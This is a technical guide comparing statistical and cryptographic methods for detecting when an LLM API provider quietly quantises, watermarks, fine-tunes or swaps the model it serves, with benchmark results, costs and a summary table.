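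The log-rank also detects some changes that the Hamming kernel misses. In the earlier example, the altered model answers "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France", and the Hamming MMD is zero. The trusted copy would rank "Italy" low after "Paris is in", so these answers would have higher log-rank scores than any of the trusted copy's own answers.

Because the test sends each prompt once, it cannot detect distortion-free watermarks, which leave almost no trace unless the auditor repeats a prompt. The test might also miss a change that makes the endpoint's text more typical on some prompts and less typical on others, because it pools the positions from all prompts.

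On live services, the two tests mostly agreed. Both rejected Llama-3.2 3B from the providers Nebius and Novita in at least 94 per cent of trials. For Gemma-2 9B on Nebius, the rank-based test rejected the model in 31 per cent of trials and the MMD test in 43 per cent, both below the researchers' threshold of 50 per cent. The rank-based test was less sensitive to hardware. It rejected the same model on a different GPU in 6 to 9 per cent of trials, compared with 8 to 14 per cent for the MMD test.

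An auditor who has the model's weights and is worried about 4-bit quantisation should prefer the rank-based test to MMD, or run both. The rank-based test doesn't work on closed models, because the auditor has to score the text with a trusted copy of the model.

### Using log probabilities from the API

When an API returns log probabilities, the auditor can see small changes without estimating them from word counts. In the earlier near-tie, quantisation lowers the probability of "film" from 0.52 to 0.47. With 25 such prompts, an MMD audit needs about 140 completions per prompt to detect the shift. With log probabilities, every response includes the value for "film", which changes from −0.65 to −0.76.

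Log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, because rounding depends on what else the server is processing, so one different value does not prove that the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues' paper on log probability tracking handles this by averaging. The auditor sends the single letter "x" several times in each of two periods and asks for one token of output. An API typically returns the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens. If a token is missing from one response, the auditor gives it the lowest value in that response. The auditor then averages each token's log probability within each period. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

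To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 290 altered versions of five models with up to 8 billion parameters each. The changes range from a single fine-tuning step on one example to the removal of all the weights. The researchers scored each method by its AUC, also called AUROC.

| Method | AUC | Tokens per test (input and output) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
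| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 48 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | about 220,000 | $332 |
| Hamming MMD test | 0.670 | about 49,000 | $146 |

The yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and one completion per prompt every hour. A test that compares two samples of ten completions per prompt therefore uses 20 hours of data, and collecting enough data for a full test every hour would cost about 20 times as much.

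The gap in sensitivity was largest for pruning, which sets some weights to zero. The MMD test reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half the weights were removed, whereas log probability tracking reached it with one weight in 1,024 removed. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to a model, was hard to detect with any of the methods.

TinyChange contains only fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, so these results provide little evidence about quantisation or watermarking. Quantisation rounds nearly every weight, so it should usually change the log probabilities too, but the experiment did not measure this. If the provider's software reports the log probabilities before it applies a watermark or a wrong temperature, they will look normal even though the text is affected. The MMD test would also do better on a benchmark with larger changes, and many customers would not care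 about a change as small as a single fine-tuning step.

The live monitoring described earlier used this method and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had nine across 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none across 19. For one model on the provider Chutes, the names of the top tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the tokenizer changed. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and neither can a comparison of an API with a local copy. It therefore suits an auditor who wants to know whether an endpoint has changed since last week.

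Its main limitation is that many endpoints don't return the log probabilities it needs. Of 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded, 164 (23 per cent) did. In a March 2025 survey of eleven providers, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for the top 20 tokens and five other providers returned fewer. Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon Bedrock and Nebius returned none, though Nebius must have added them soon afterwards, since Chauvin and colleagues tracked 36 of its endpoints later that year. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

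### Finding prompts where two tokens tie

If the API returns only text, the auditor can still make a test more sensitive by choosing prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token, because a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs in their 2026 paper.

The effect depends on the temperature. Suppose two tokens compete, the gap between their logits is Δ, and a change to the model shifts the gap by a small amount δ. At temperature T, the first token's probability p changes by about p(1 − p)δ/T. The variance of a single draw is p(1 − p), so the squared signal-to-noise ratio for each draw is

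p(1 − p) δ² / T²

If the tokens are tied, p is ½ at every temperature and the ratio is δ²/4T², which grows without limit as the temperature falls. If there is any gap, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−Δ/T), much faster than T² does, and the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a full vocabulary and call it a phase transition.

For example, suppose a change shifts the gap by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, this moves a tied token's probability from 0.5 to 0.5025, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it moves the same token's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, which takes a few dozen. But if the gap had started at 0.2, the top token's probability at that lower temperature would be almost exactly 1 both before and after the change.

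Two logits should almost never be exactly equal, but computers store them with limited precision, so ties can occur. Server conditions can also reverse the order of two nearly equal logits from one request to the next. To find border inputs, the auditor sends random one-token prompts to the endpoint three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. The auditor then collects 50 first tokens for each of five border inputs as a reference, and three per input at every later check.

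The simplest test, which reports a change whenever a token appears on one side only, would raise too many false alarms with three samples per prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, three draws all give the same one with probability 2 × (½)³ = ¼, so an unchanged model would trigger the alarm on at least one of five prompts about 76 per cent of the time. The researchers instead used the total variation distance, averaged over the prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of token frequencies.

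On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method, B3IT, reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The MMD test at temperature zero reached 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still reached 0.87 when the model had changed by a single fine-tuning step. The benchmark did not include quantisation or watermarks.

Most of this advantage probably comes from the prompts rather than the statistic. A one-hot MMD test on the same first tokens would add up the squared differences in frequency instead of the absolute ones, so it would probably perform about as well. An auditor who already has code for the MMD test could therefore keep using it and still benefit from border inputs.

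B3IT also works on many commercial APIs. The researchers searched 131 endpoints on OpenRouter, covering 78 models, and found at least one border input on 73 per cent of them after 1,000 prompts. With 2,000 prompts, and extra reasoning tokens for models whose reasoning cannot be switched off, the share rose to 78 per cent. The method did not work for the two gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock, because their reasoning was hidden and the researchers could not see the first token.

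In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. According to Together's public changelog, one occurred because the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B, on 29 January 2026. At these endpoints' prices, hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint.

Border inputs are less useful for comparing an endpoint with a local copy. When two providers served the same model, a prompt's odds of being a border input on one were only 2.4 times as high if it was a border input on the other. Ordinary differences in hardware and software can therefore create or remove ties. An auditor has to search for border inputs on each endpoint separately, and may have to repeat the search after a change.

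This test would probably also fail to detect a distortion-free watermark. Such a watermark works by controlling the random choice between tokens, and at temperature zero there is almost no random choice to control.

### Monitoring with embeddings

The company Project VAIL monitors endpoints without searching for special prompts. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe its system, which sends a fixed set of prompts to every endpoint and converts the short answers to embeddings. Each round takes 800 requests, and the researchers call the result a fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, they compute the energy distance for each prompt and add up the results:

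2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are embeddings of two answers from the first fingerprint, and Y and Y′ are the same for the second. This is the squared MMD with similarity defined as minus the distance between two embeddings. The method is therefore related to the tests in this guide, with a kernel that depends more on an answer's meaning than on its exact wording.

The system shuffles answers within each prompt to get a p-value, and adds up evidence over successive fingerprints until the evidence passes a threshold. Every comparison uses the same first fingerprint, so if that fingerprint is unusual, it could lower every later p-value. The paper does not measure the false positive rate, though the system recorded no extra alarms in its controlled tests.

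In those tests, the researchers changed a model on their own server while the system took a fingerprint every hour. The system detected a switch from bf16 to int8 on Qwen2.5 14B at the next fingerprint, and it detected a new model family, a new version and different serving software just as quickly. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. The int8 result is encouraging because the Hamming test often misses int8 with smaller samples. But the researchers did not run the two tests on the same data, so it is unclear which is better.

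In November 2025, the system tracked several providers of the model Kimi K2. Nearly every new fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while Moonshot AI, the model's developer, had none. The following month, the provider Parasail confirmed that an alarm coincided with a move to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, although nobody had announced or confirmed a change to the model itself.

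### When the provider cooperates

A provider can make an audit far more sensitive by letting the auditor control the random numbers. When software samples a token, it can draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick the token whose range contains that number. In the four-word example, a number below 0.44 gives "all" and a number from 0.44 to 0.77 gives "the". The random seed determines these numbers, so two copies of the model with the same seed and sampling method should pick the same words, apart from rare rounding differences.

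Suppose quantisation lowers the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.42 and raises that of "the" to 0.35. The two copies then disagree whenever the shared random number falls between 0.42 and 0.44, or about once in 50 draws. An auditor who could only count words would need nearly 10,000 draws from each side to detect this shift with a power of 0.8. The auditor can also compare each later token by giving the trusted copy the text the endpoint has produced so far.

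Token-DiFR, from *DiFR*, is a method of this kind. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it compares the endpoint's tokens with those of a trusted reference, with both using the same seed or both running at temperature zero. The auditor still has to allow for legitimate differences in hardware and software. The seeded version should also detect a distortion-free watermark, because the watermark replaces the random numbers from the shared seed with its own.

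A provider could prove which model it runs by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area in some processors that can produce a signed record of the software loaded into it. If the record covers the weights and the serving software, the auditor can check that both are what the provider promised, without a statistical test. Cai and colleagues consider this approach promising, but it requires suitable hardware and a willing provider. The auditor also needs proof that the answers came from the protected machine, since a provider could run one such machine and send most requests elsewhere.

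Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting the hardware, but they are still too slow for a busy API. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM takes several minutes to prove a single result from a 13-billion-parameter model. They note that TOPLOC, which checks compact hashes instead, needs much less computation but still depends on the provider taking part.

### Where the MMD test remains the better choice

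Log probability tracking and B3IT are cheap because they use only one token of output, so they can miss changes that appear later in an answer. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, without affecting the first token. One-token prompts also put almost nothing in the KV cache, so they are a poor way to find out whether a provider has quantised it. The MMD test can compare completions of hundreds of tokens, and its prompts can be as long as the auditor can afford.

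A customer cannot tell from an alarm on the prompt "x" whether the model's contract summaries or generated code have changed. The MMD test can use the customer's own prompts, but the rank-based test can do so only if the auditor has the model's weights. For a closed model, the MMD test can use the developer's API or an earlier sample as the reference.

The MMD test also estimates the size of the difference between models, and this estimate correlated moderately with the gap in their accuracy on HumanEval. Border inputs are poor at measuring the size of a change because they are so sensitive. Once a small change has broken a tie, a much larger change can look the same, so B3IT may give similar readings for one fine-tuning step and for a new model. The mean difference in log probabilities reflects the size of a change, but only for the first token.

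Some narrower questions have their own tests. The random strings of IRIS can reveal 4-bit quantisation, and specialised tests look for known watermarks. If the auditor suspects that the provider has swapped in a different model altogether, a text classifier may be enough. Cai and colleagues cite accuracies of about 98 per cent for distinguishing different models and 80 per cent for distinguishing sizes of the same model, although their own classifiers failed to detect quantised copies. Asking the model what it is works poorly. In their experiments, the responses identified the model's family and developer but were reliable about size or precision less than 5 per cent of the time, and a system prompt could make a model identify itself as another.

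For regular monitoring, an auditor can run an inexpensive test every hour, tracking log probabilities or border inputs, and follow up with the more thorough MMD test on their own prompts when the hourly test signals a possible change. They should also run the MMD test against the published weights at the start, because neither monitoring method can detect a change that the provider made before monitoring began.

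| Test | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming MMD | Text, and samples from any reference | 250 requests, up to $0.14 for short completions in 2024 | Usually detects 4-bit models; unreliable for int8 on small models | Small changes; rare substitutions |
| Approximate goodness-of-fit | Text, and the reference's probabilities | Same requests as MMD | Better than two-sample tests only below 1,000 completions | Long completions that never repeat |
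| Rank-based uniformity | Text, and the model's weights | 100 requests, plus 10,000 local completions | Usually better than MMD for 4-bit models; poor for 8-bit | Distortion-free watermarks; closed models |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Detects some single fine-tuning steps; quantisation untested | Earlier changes; later tokens; some watermarks |
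| Border inputs (B3IT) | Text, at temperature zero | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Detects some single fine-tuning steps; quantisation untested | Earlier changes; later tokens; hidden reasoning |
| Energy distance | Text | 800 short requests per check | Detected int8 in one trial; slow for small temperature changes | Earlier changes; wording that keeps its meaning |
| Seeded token checks | Text, weights and a shared seed | Few requests, plus local computation | Potentially very high, since every token is a check | Providers that ignore the seed |
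| Attested hardware | A cooperating provider with suitable chips | Paid mostly by the provider | Exact for whatever the signed record covers | Requests sent to other machines |
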